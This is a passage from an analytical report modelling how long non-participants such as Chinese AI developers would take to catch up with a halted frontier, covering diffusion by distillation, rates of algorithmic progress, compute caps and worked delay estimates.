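Without diffusion, *u* is zero and the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind needs six months to reach the halted frontier. The ratio is about 1.4 when *u* is 1 and about 2 when *u* is 4.

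The ratio rises because diffusion helps a follower less as the gap closes. It has less left to copy, and once it is close to the frontier it has to find most of the remaining improvements itself. The table shows this for a follower that starts six months behind with a *u* of 3.9.

| Months since the halt | Gap remaining | Speed, relative to the start | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
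| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. When it reaches the halted frontier, it is progressing at a fifth of its original speed. From then on it relies on its own research, so the delay formula applies the slowdown factor, *N*, to all further progress.

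### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Gan chose the example's six-month lead and 12-month catch-up to match estimates by the AI Futures Project. In its August 2026 post on pacing, the project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It explains only briefly why catching up would take longer than the current lead, saying that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models (training on their answers) and from using algorithms discovered in America. It gives no data or calculation for either estimate.

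Gan treats both as judgments and works backward from them to the amount of diffusion they imply:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time | *u* | Diffusion's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% |

The last column can't serve as evidence for the 12-month figure, because Gan derived it from that figure. It is also very sensitive to the raw lead. If a forecaster instead keeps *u* at 3.9 and varies the lead from four to eight months, the catch-up time ranges from 8 to 16 months.

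The full model lets the follower's own research speed up:

d*F*/d*t* = *a* × e^(γ*t*) × φ(*F*) + δ*G*

*F* is the follower's capability. The follower's research capacity grows at rate γ, doubling every year as it adds compute. The function φ describes how much more productive research becomes as models improve, and it rises by a factor of ten between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. The leader halts at the Automated Coder.

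Fitted to the same six and 12 months, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month in the full model, compared with about 13 percent in the simple version. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress in the full model, but the monthly rate can be lower because the follower's own research contributes a growing share over the year.

In this calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability and date, an *N* of 7.6. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, so a follower this slow would have 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, much less than the earlier estimates for any Chinese project. But with the conversion from the AI Futures Project's model, *N* = *k*^0.78, an *N* of 7.6 corresponds to a *k* of about 13. This is within the range of 6.4 to 16 estimated earlier for a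 Chinese company with 15 percent of the country's chips. The calibration is therefore plausible for one company, although the 1.7 percent is too low to use as an estimate of Chinese compute.

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a single-author preprint. The author used AI software to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. Readers can easily verify the formulas, so the assumed inputs are a bigger concern.

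### Nobody has measured how much followers rely on diffusion

Several authors infer that Chinese developers rely heavily on diffusion because their models have followed American ones so closely. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and that regular copying explains a lag this steady better than independent innovation. The institute is an advocacy group that wants the government to act against copying.

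A steady lag is weak evidence that a follower relies on copying the leader. In Gan's model, as in the compute-growth model, a follower can keep a constant lag without any diffusion. With half the leader's compute, it stays exactly six months behind. A chart of the two countries' best models would look the same whether the follower was copying or doing independent research on a growing stock of chips. The chart would differ only after a halt, which would slow a follower that copies but not one that does its own research.

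mtslive, in *America First*, starts from an apparent contradiction in the American debate. People who warn that China would overtake a slower United States often also say that Chinese developers mostly copy American models. If they do, slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The article calls its own argument speculative and proposes a new metric: how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. It also points out that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American companies now use, so diffusion runs in both directions.

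The analyst scaling01's projection in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) seems to support a catch-up time of about a year. In July 2026, the "backward-looking" gap, or raw lead, was about five months. The "forward-looking" gap, the time a follower needs to reach the current frontier, was 11 months on China's national trend, or just under nine if either of two fast-improving Chinese companies stayed on its own trend.

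However, this projection assumes no halt. American companies keep releasing better models, and Chinese developers can keep learning from them. The forward-looking gap is longer because its target, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was well ahead of other models, and scaling01 counts from its release in April. A halt at Mythos Preview's level would leave Chinese developers with no newer American models to learn from, so catching up would probably take longer than projected. scaling01 also says that nobody knows how much distillation helps Chinese developers.

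Another check is to compare estimates of how far behind China would be without diffusion. In Gan's model, the earlier lag formula, ln *k* / *g*, becomes ln *N* / γ, which gives about 35 months for Gan's follower. ChinaTalk's estimate was only 13 to 14 months. In Gan's model, a lag that short would mean that Chinese developers' own research runs at almost half the leader's speed and that diffusion supplies about a third of their progress. They would then catch up with a halted leader in a little over seven months.

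Anthropic claims that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That is also well short of 35 months, even though it includes the effect of having fewer chips. Both Anthropic's and ChinaTalk's figures are estimates, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants these policies. The conversion assumes that research capacity doubles every year. Still, judging by both figures, 12 months is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

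How diffusion fades is also an assumption. Followers might copy each advance after a fixed delay, such as six months for a distilled version of each American model. They would then keep their full speed until they had copied the last model, and would catch up in six months no matter how much they relied on copying. But if some of the leader's methods never leak, a follower might have to rediscover the hardest parts, and catching up could take longer than in Gan's model.

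Theft fits the equation worst because a single successful theft of the leader's best model would cut *C* to almost zero, which a smooth monthly rate can't describe. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to resist theft by a determined state. It argues that slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead at superhuman levels of capability.

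### How compute changes the catch-up time

Gan also considers followers with more compute. In every row of the table except the last, the follower still starts six months behind and at the same speed, but more of that speed comes from its own research and less from diffusion. In the last row, the follower has the leader's full research capacity and no diffusion. The last two columns show how long the follower needs if it also stops training at first and resumes after 12 or 24 months.

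| Diffusion's initial share | Own research, relative to the leader's | Starts at once | Starts after 12 months | Starts after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Of two followers that start equally far behind and at the same speed, the one that relies on its own research catches up sooner, because that research does not fade. The follower in the last row catches up in less time than the raw lead because it was already gaining on the leader before the halt.

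The later starts apply to a state that joins a halt and then withdraws or cheats. Both countries' capabilities stay frozen until then, but their compute keeps growing. After a year, the follower's own research runs twice as fast as it would have at the start, and after two years four times as fast. Diffusion does not speed up in the model, so the delay most helps followers that rely on their own research. By month 24, the catch-up time has fallen to 28 percent of its original value for a follower without diffusion and to 48 percent for Gan's main follower.

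These times are counted from the day the follower resumes. A state that waits a year and then needs 8.6 months reaches the frontier in month 20.6, later than if it had never stopped. But participants would have less warning, and a plan that relies on having 12 months to respond would be out of date within the first year. Gan repeated the calculation with a takeoff period twice as long, and the figure after 24 months rose only from 5.7 to 5.8 months.

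The same equations can use the slowdown factors estimated earlier for China, such as the *N* of 5.6 for a company with 15 percent of China's chips. If that company is six months behind and keeping pace, diffusion has to supply about 75 percent of its progress, and the company catches up with a halted leader in 10.7 months.

A halt might also lead the Chinese government to pool the country's chips. Pooling half of them lowers *N* to 2.2. If diffusion continues at the same rate, the catch-up time falls to about 6.4 months. Pooling 90 percent lowers *N* to 1.4 and the catch-up time to about 4.7 months. Both figures assume that the government combines the chips on the first day, which would be difficult. They still show that a forecaster should not combine a 12-month catch-up time with a low *k* for a Chinese national project, because the 12-month estimate is for a much weaker follower.

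### What would slow a follower down

Participants can try to lengthen the catch-up time by restricting a follower's chips, which slows its own research, or by protecting their models and methods, which slows diffusion. Gan estimates these effects in the full model:

| Change | Catch-up time | Added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Own research speed cut by 25% | 13.5 | 1.5 |
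| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 | 2.9 |

Diffusion seems to have the largest effect, but the cuts being compared differ in size. In the same equations, halving the follower's own research speed would add about 3.7 months, more than halving diffusion does.

In the simple version of the model, for small changes, slowing non-participants' own research by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the raw lead to the catch-up time. Slowing diffusion by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is only eight months, a 10 percent cut in diffusion adds about 0.2 months, while the same cut in own research still adds 0.6. The case for concentrating on security therefore depends on diffusion being as important as Gan's calibration implies.

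Halving diffusion may also be hard. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event on competition with China said the United States probably can't fully stop illicit distillation, and recommended restricting the computing power that Chinese developers need for everything else. A halt on training doesn't make distillation harder, because the leader's best models stay in service.

Slower growth in a follower's research capacity is easier to imagine. Chan told the House select committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. If a follower with Gan's calibration added no compute after the halt, it would catch up in about 15 months instead of 12. Even if diffusion ended completely on the first day, the follower would catch up in about 20 months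 as long as its compute kept growing.

For an open non-participant about six months behind, a *C* of 6 to 12 months is reasonable. Values near 5 months suit a pooled national project, and those near 15 months a follower with no new chips. The choice of *C* matters most for a country that halts alone and plans to resume before a rival passes it. The AI Futures Project concludes from its own estimate that American action alone could gain "at most a year or so".

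### When a slower leader loses its lead

Participants may decide to slow down instead of stopping. Let ν be the speed at which the leader still advances. The gap then changes at a rate of ν − *a* − δ*G*, and it moves toward a resting level:

resting gap = (ν − *a*) / δ

Diffusion can't carry a follower past the leader, because the follower has nothing left to copy once they are level. If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone, the gap between them settles at zero or more and the follower never overtakes. A slower leader eventually loses its lead, unless it reaches the final milestone first.

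In the earlier example, where *u* is 3.9, the leader's full speed is 4.9 times the follower's own research speed. If the leader slows to twice the follower's own speed, the gap shrinks toward 26 percent of its original size. The leader stays ahead, but if it later halted completely, the follower would catch up in about 5 months instead of 12. If the leader slows to half the follower's own speed, the follower passes it after about 16 months.

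The condition is easier to apply in terms of compute. The leader stays ahead if it keeps using at least as much research compute as the follower, adjusted for efficiency. This is because when they are level, both have equally capable models to help with research, so the one with more usable research compute moves faster. In Gan's calibration, the leader must use at least about 0.86 percent of its total compute for research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it uses only 0.5 percent, it loses its lead after about 20 months.

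A stronger follower raises the minimum greatly. If the leader normally uses half its compute for research, the minimum is 50 percent divided by *k*. This is 5.4 percent for a Chinese company with a *k* of 9.2 and 18 percent for a national project with a *k* of 2.8. These figures assume that both sides' compute grows at the same rate.

The minimum also limits how long a leader can delay TED-AI by slowing down alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months, because the leader's total compute keeps growing. The table shows the results of the same formula for a leader that stays at the minimum throughout.

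| Follower | Leader's minimum research share | Takeoff period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's calibration | 0.86% | 47 months | 29 months |
| *k* = 9.2 | 5.4% | 32 months | 14 months |
| *k* = 2.8 | 18% | 24 months | 6 months |

In Gan's calibration, this delay is much longer than the 5.2 months that a leader gains by stopping for a year and then returning to full speed. But the follower almost catches up with a leader at the minimum by the end. Gan finds that a leader using 5 percent of its compute for research would always stay at least 4.5 months of catch-up time ahead, and one using 2.5 percent would stay at least 2.9 months ahead. A government that chose the longest possible delay would therefore need a very accurate estimate of the follower's compute, and would have little time to react if that estimate was too low.

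## Vary the rate of algorithmic progress

A project that can't get more chips can still reach the halted frontier by finding or copying better methods. Let *A* be the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If the project's largest training run is *k* times too small for that capability with the methods known on the day of the halt, the wait is:

years = ln *k* / ln *A*

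If *k* is 10 and *A* is 3, the compute needed falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two, so the project can train the model shortly after the second year. The four rates in the table come from published estimates.

| | *A* = 3 | *A* = 6 | *A* = 16 | *A* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| *k* = 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

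Cutting compute to a tenth only doubles the wait, while using the highest of these rates instead of the lowest shortens it by almost three quarters. Growth in compute has the same effect as faster algorithmic progress, so a project that doubles its compute every year at an *A* of 3 closes the gap as fast as one with fixed compute at an *A* of 6.

The formula assumes that the project starts with the leader's methods and that *A* stays constant whatever happens to research. Both assumptions probably make it underestimate the wait for a project working alone.

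### Where the published rates come from

The 3x rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. They modified it so that the effective size and the effective amount of text grow exponentially with the calendar year, then fitted it to models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to progress of 2.8x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, a guess of about 4x by Amodei in 2025 and a figure of about 3x from a study of what companies charge for running models.

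Progress in this equation depends only on the year, which implies that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. This is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make estimated growth up to nine times slower.

The rate of 6x comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, then estimated *A* in two steps:

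1. They looked at families of models that share the same methods and differ in training compute. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.
2. They removed the effect of compute from the scores of frontier models. What remained rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

The first step depends on just 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations give rates of 5x and 4x, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

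*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest rates. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who also co-wrote the draft treaty, used a more direct method. For each of a series of capability levels, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them to see how fast the compute needed was falling. The median rate was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted more was 57x a year, which he rounds to 60x.

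The lines give rates ranging from 2x a year at one level to 30,000x at another. In an online discussion, one critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also thought it overestimates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and newer reasoning models partly replace training compute with inference compute. Scher reran the analysis without two models the critic had singled out as inefficient, and the weighted average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. Scher's overall estimate of 20x ended up fairly close to the critic's forecast for one capability level, which implied about 13x over the following year.

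| Estimate | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1–50x |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10x | 2–50x |
| Scher's overall estimate for catch-up | 20x | 2–200x |

The first range is a 95 percent interval from a later update of the data, the second covers the three Llama families, and the last two are 80 percent intervals based on judgment. The ranges overlap enough to be consistent with a single true rate, but the true rates probably differ because the studies measure different things.

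### Catching up and advancing alone

Scher separates two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, for a given path of compute. His estimate of 16x to 60x covers only catch-up progress.

Catch-up can be faster because a follower can distill a finished model and already knows that the capability is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled small language model. It kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from with 3 percent of the training compute, so distillation alone cut compute by a factor of more than 30.

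Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models because their compute totals omit the compute used to train the original model. Scher included them because followers will normally have existing models to learn from. In a partial halt, including them makes sense while non-participants are catching up, since they can distill the halted frontier model. Excluding them makes sense after that, because, as Epoch AI points out, distillation can't take a non-participant past the model it distills.

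The estimate of *C*, the time to reach the halted frontier, should therefore use the catch-up rate, and estimates of progress after that should use a frontier rate. Suppose a project with a *k* of 10 wants to reach a milestone that takes ten times as much effective compute as the halted frontier. At a catch-up rate of 16x, it reaches the halted frontier after 0.8 years. At a frontier rate of 3x, it reaches the milestone 2.1 years later, for a total of 2.9 years. Using 16x throughout would give 1.7 years, and using 3x throughout would give 4.2 years.

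The catch-up rates are roughly consistent with the earlier estimates of *C*. A Chinese company with a *k* of 9.2 would need about ten months at 16x and six and a half at 60x, both within the earlier range of 6 to 12 months. This is only a rough check, because Scher's lines follow whichever developer in the world first reached a capability with little compute, and a particular non-participant will often be slower. His data also come from a period when leaders kept publishing and releasing new models, which a halt would interrupt.

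A forecaster should estimate *C* with either a catch-up rate or a separate model of diffusion, but not both, because the catch-up rate already includes the benefits of copying.

### How much research fits under a compute cap

All these rates come from a period when developers' compute grew every year. If discovering better methods takes a lot of compute, *A* would fall once a halt or a chip shortage restricted experiments.

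Barnett's catalog of 36 innovations suggests that many needed little compute. Capping researchers' total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would capping their hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His list also allows a comparison with the draft treaty's two limits, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

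| Cap on total operations | Innovations that fit |
|---|---|
| GPT-2's training compute | About half |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 |

The treaty's limits would have excluded even fewer than this, because they apply to single runs, whereas Barnett adds up all the experiments in a publication. This helps explain why the treaty bans algorithmic research as well as large runs.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. Some still need many chips at once. One method for splitting a model across machines used hardware equivalent to almost 500 H100s.

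These counts may overstate how much research could continue under a cap. Barnett had data only on published experiments, so he leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models. Closed companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their methods, which may take more compute than the published ones. If compute requirements keep rising at the same rate until 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and innovations that use a significant number of operations will need about 10^24 FLOP.

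However, the researchers whose work Barnett catalogs were not trying to save compute. Under a cap, they would probably use compute more sparingly and look for different kinds of improvement.

The catalog can show whether a project could have made each discovery, but it gives little information about how quickly. Even a covert project with 300,000 H100e would have 300 times the hardware that Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028, so it could probably run any one experiment in the catalog. But the leader could have run many more of them at once, and nobody knows in advance which will work.

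### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Barnett also counts each innovation once, however much compute it saves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the savings and found that a few innovations account for most of them, and that the amount these innovations save depends on the size of the training run.

Researchers trained small language models and removed recent improvements one at a time to see how much more compute each model then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than 2x, and they saved less together than separately. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7x over the LSTM, an older type of network, but a model with all of the improvements saved only 7.9x.

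Then they compared LSTMs with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. At one level of error it needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, and at a lower level of error, which takes larger runs to reach, it needed 29 times less. Extending these curves to a typical large run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives this breakdown of progress since 2012:

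| Source of the saving | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7x |
| All other improvements studied | 2.6x |
| Total | 3,360x |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total, measured logarithmically. The total corresponds to about 2.1x a year, below the 2.8x in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, progress over the whole period may have been 20x, or about 1.3x a year.

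Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses these results to estimate how quickly efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed fixed. It estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The slower rate raises the wait for a project with a *k* of 10 from 1.9 to 3.6 years. Nearly all of the progress at constant compute came from the switch to the Transformer, so a project that already uses Transformers and finds no comparable improvement may take longer than 13 months to double its efficiency.

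Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point using a series of ever-larger models that all share the same recent design. The efficiency of these models grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the new design's advantage over them is a constant 2x. A high historical rate is therefore compatible with no further progress over the best current methods.

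A new method that behaved like the Transformer would also help a smaller project less. In the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so a non-participant with a tenth of the leader's compute would get somewhat less than half the leader's saving. It might also overlook the method, since the advantage would be harder to see in small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute, so a project with fixed compute might never reach the frontier.

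### How far to trust the scaling result

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips, and their largest models had about 29 million parameters. As Epoch AI notes, applying the results to modern training runs means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two curves' slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total saving could range from 485x to about 36,000x, even with the curves held to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gains across that range, so that finding is more secure than the 3,360x estimate.

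The experiments also leave out important sources of progress, including methods developed after 2023, better training data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress has come from better data. It observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale. If progress continued without much more compute, a non-participant could keep improving its models with the chips it has.

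It is unclear whether these other improvements depend on scale. Forethought expects that reinforcement learning does, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reward it, and small models stop improving sooner. But Forethought also cites a paper that found filtering training data helps at small scales and becomes harmful with enough compute. An improvement like that would help a non-participant more than the leader.

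Barnett's and Gundlach's results are compatible. Google researchers developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight chips, using 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so that work would have fit under both of Barnett's caps. The Transformer's largest compute savings came later, when developers used it in training runs hundreds of times larger. A limit on chips may therefore do little to stop a project from discovering a method but still prevent it from getting most of the benefit.

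Forethought concludes that if most improvements depend on scale, a cap on training runs would stay effective for longer than steady algorithmic progress of 3x a year implies, and the case for banning research would be weaker. In that case, a plan that restricts research but lets training runs keep growing, as *AI 2040: Plan A* does, would work less well than expected, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice.

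For a non-participant advancing alone, an *A* of 3 is a reasonable starting point while its compute is growing, but a value near 2 is better if its training compute is fixed. Epoch AI's guess of 10x would be too high here because it includes gains from distillation.

### The effect of slower research

A shortage of chips also slows research itself. If the exponential rate of software progress falls by a factor *f*, the yearly gain drops from *A* to *A*^(1/*f*), and the wait becomes:

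years = *f* × ln *k* / ln *A*

In the AI Futures Project's inputs for a tenfold cut in research compute, *f* is about 2.5 today and up to 4.5 once AI systems do most of the research. If *A* is 3 and *f* is 2.5, yearly progress falls to 1.55x.

This formula still assumes that the slower rate lasts. With constant research effort, progress slows further as improvements get harder to find. If β measures how quickly this happens, as before, the wait is:

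years = *f* × (*k*^β − 1) / (β × ln *A*)

With β at 0.6, the wait is 2.2 times as long as in the simpler formula if *k* is 10, and 5.4 times as long if *k* is 100. If the follower's methods also start behind the leader's, the same reasoning gives a wait of 15 years, the same as the compute-growth model gave for a project with frozen compute. The table shows the wait in years when *k* is 10.

| *A* | Research not slowed | *f* = 2.5 | *f* = 4.5 | *f* = 2.5, with ideas getting harder |
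|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 11 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The bottom row overstates the wait for a follower that can copy. A shortage of chips slows the follower's own research but has much less effect on what it learns from the leader's finished models. Nobody has measured how catch-up progress divides between the two, but suppose, for illustration, that a catch-up rate of 16x combines 3x from the follower's own research with 5.3x from copying. If *f* is 2.5 and applies only to the follower's own research, the combined rate falls to about 8x and the wait rises from 0.8 years to 1.1, rather than to the 2.1 the table would give.

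The rate of software progress also affects *N*, partly through β, and it is the largest source of uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's estimate for a tenfold cut in compute. If the same research effort produced faster progress in the past than a forecaster assumed, improvements must be easier to find, so β is lower. For example, if β is 0.6 when *A* is 3, then an *A* of 10 with the same growth in research effort implies a β of about 0.29, and *N* falls from 6.1 to 5.4.

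A higher *A* has a larger effect on *d*, the time the leader would have needed on frozen inputs. Raising *A* from 3 to 10 roughly halves *d*. The non-participant's time after catching up is *N* × *d*, so it falls by more than half. If *d* comes from a published forecast, that forecast already assumes some rate of software progress, and *N* should be calculated with the same rate.

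## Work three cases from compliant share to years of delay

All three cases use the delay formula, *C* + *N* × *d* − *b*. In Cases 1 and 2, the halt begins when the leader has the Automated Coder, and the milestone is TED-AI. At full speed, the leader would have needed 9, 12 or 18 months to reach TED-AI (*b*), a range that covers the AI Futures Model's published medians. If the leader's research capacity was doubling every year, the same work on frozen inputs would have taken about 12, 17 or 32 months (*d*).

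The delay formula keeps the non-participant's compute fixed. If its research capacity grows at a continuous rate *h* from the first day of the halt, it reaches the milestone after this many years:

ln(e^(*hC*) + *h* × *N* × *d*) / *h*

Subtracting *b* gives the delay. For capacity that doubles every year, *h* is 0.69.

### Case 1: one large outsider or ten small ones

Suppose the leader has 20 percent of the world's AI compute and joins a halt that covers 80 percent of the world total. Suppose also that everyone uses their chips equally well. If a single lab has the remaining 20 percent, it has as much compute as the leader had, so *k* is 1 and *N* is 1. If ten projects have 2 percent each, *k* is 10 and *N* is about 6.

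A lab as large as the leader is probably close to the frontier already, so its catch-up time, *C*, is short. For the smaller projects, we use the values estimated earlier for a follower about six months behind.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's time to TED-AI, *b* | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| **One lab:** *N* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *C* | 0 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Delay, compute frozen | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
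| Delay, capacity doubling yearly | 0 | 0.1 years | 0.2 years |
| **Ten projects:** *N* | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| *C* | 6 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Delay, compute frozen | 3.2 years | 8.7 years | 21 years |
| Delay, capacity doubling yearly | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |

For the ten projects, the middle estimate with frozen compute is 1 + 6 × 1.44 − 1, or 8.7 years. For the single lab, it is 0.25 + 1.44 − 1, or 0.7 years. The delay is about twelve times as long for the ten projects, even though the compliant share is 80 percent in both cases. If the single lab keeps buying chips, the halt delays frontier capability by a few weeks.

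Different compliant shares can also give the same delay. If nine of the ten projects joined the halt, *c* would rise from 80 to 98 percent, but the last project would still have a *k* of 10 and arrive 8.7 years late. A longer delay would require all ten projects to join.

The estimate for ten projects depends on their staying separate. If they merged, they would match the single-lab case, and the delay would fall to less than a year. If they stayed independent but shared all their findings and duplicated no work, they would together do as much research as the leader did, and each would trail the leader only in training compute. With β at 0.6, *N* would then be about 2.4 and the delay about 3.4 years. The halt gives them a reason to cooperate, because no participant is releasing new methods for them to copy.

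### Case 2: China stays outside

In this case the United States and its allies halt, and China does not. If the allies stop renting out chips, China keeps about 3.6 million of the 4.6 million H100e that the Institute for Progress estimated for October 2026. That is 7 to 9 percent of the world's stock, so *c* is about 0.92.

The leader, OpenAI, had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its later compute has to be extrapolated. If its stock then grew at a rate between the world's (2.6-fold a year) and its own in 2025 (fourfold), it had 3.6 to 4.9 million nine months later. The calculation uses 4.2 million and assumes that the ratio of OpenAI's compute to China's stays the same until the halt begins.

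The three estimates differ in how much China pools its chips. A national project gets 90 percent of them in the low estimate, while in the high estimate companies keep competing and the largest has 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the supply of Chinese-made chips in 2025 as often defective and fragmented across developers, which is closer to the high estimate. *C* gets shorter as the project gets stronger, and chip efficiency, *e*, is 0.7 in all three.

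| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of China's compute in one project, *m* | 90% | 50% | 15% |
| *k* | 1.9 | 3.3 | 11 |
| *N* | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| *C* | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| Leader's time to TED-AI, *b* | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Delay, China's compute frozen | 1.3 years | 3.3 years | 17 years |
| Delay, China's compute growing as forecast | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
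| Delay, research capacity doubling yearly | 0.5 years | 1.0 year | 2.3 years |

The "as forecast" row uses the Institute for Progress's projection for 2027, without the rented compute. The stock of chips inside China would grow from 3.6 million to about 6 million H100e in a year. With the same exponent that converts *k* into *N* (0.78), that growth makes research about 1.5 times as fast each year. The last row gives China roughly the growth the leader had before the halt.

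The frozen estimate of 17 years is hard to believe, because China would have to add no chips in all that time. It is also far longer than the roughly four years that, according to the Institute for Progress, a generation of chips stays in use for frontier training. The middle estimate of 3.3 years falls within that period.

The compute-growth model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough check on the estimates that include growth. If China's compute grows as fast as the leader's did, a *k* of 3.3 produces a constant lag of nine months when compute grows fivefold a year and 18 months when it grows 2.2-fold. The middle estimates of 1.0 and 1.5 years are within that range, although the model leaves out diffusion.

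Access to foreign chips could change the result within a year. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. In the middle estimate with frozen compute, adding those chips to China's stock before the halt cuts the delay from 3.3 years to 1.9.

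Smuggling has already had an effect of similar size. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If smuggling also supplied a third of the 3.6 million H100e, and export controls had stopped it, the delay would be 4.6 years.

Rented compute makes less difference. If the rentals continued through the halt, the delay would fall from 3.3 to 2.6 years. That reduction may be too large. According to a ChinaTalk article, Chinese developers probably can't use distant data centers for large training runs because of the time data takes to travel. A reader of the article disagreed and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

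A national project could gain much more by spending a larger share of its compute on research. The table assumes that the project and the leader spend equal shares. If the leader was spending half its compute on research and the Chinese project spent all of its own, the frozen delay would fall to 1.7 years.

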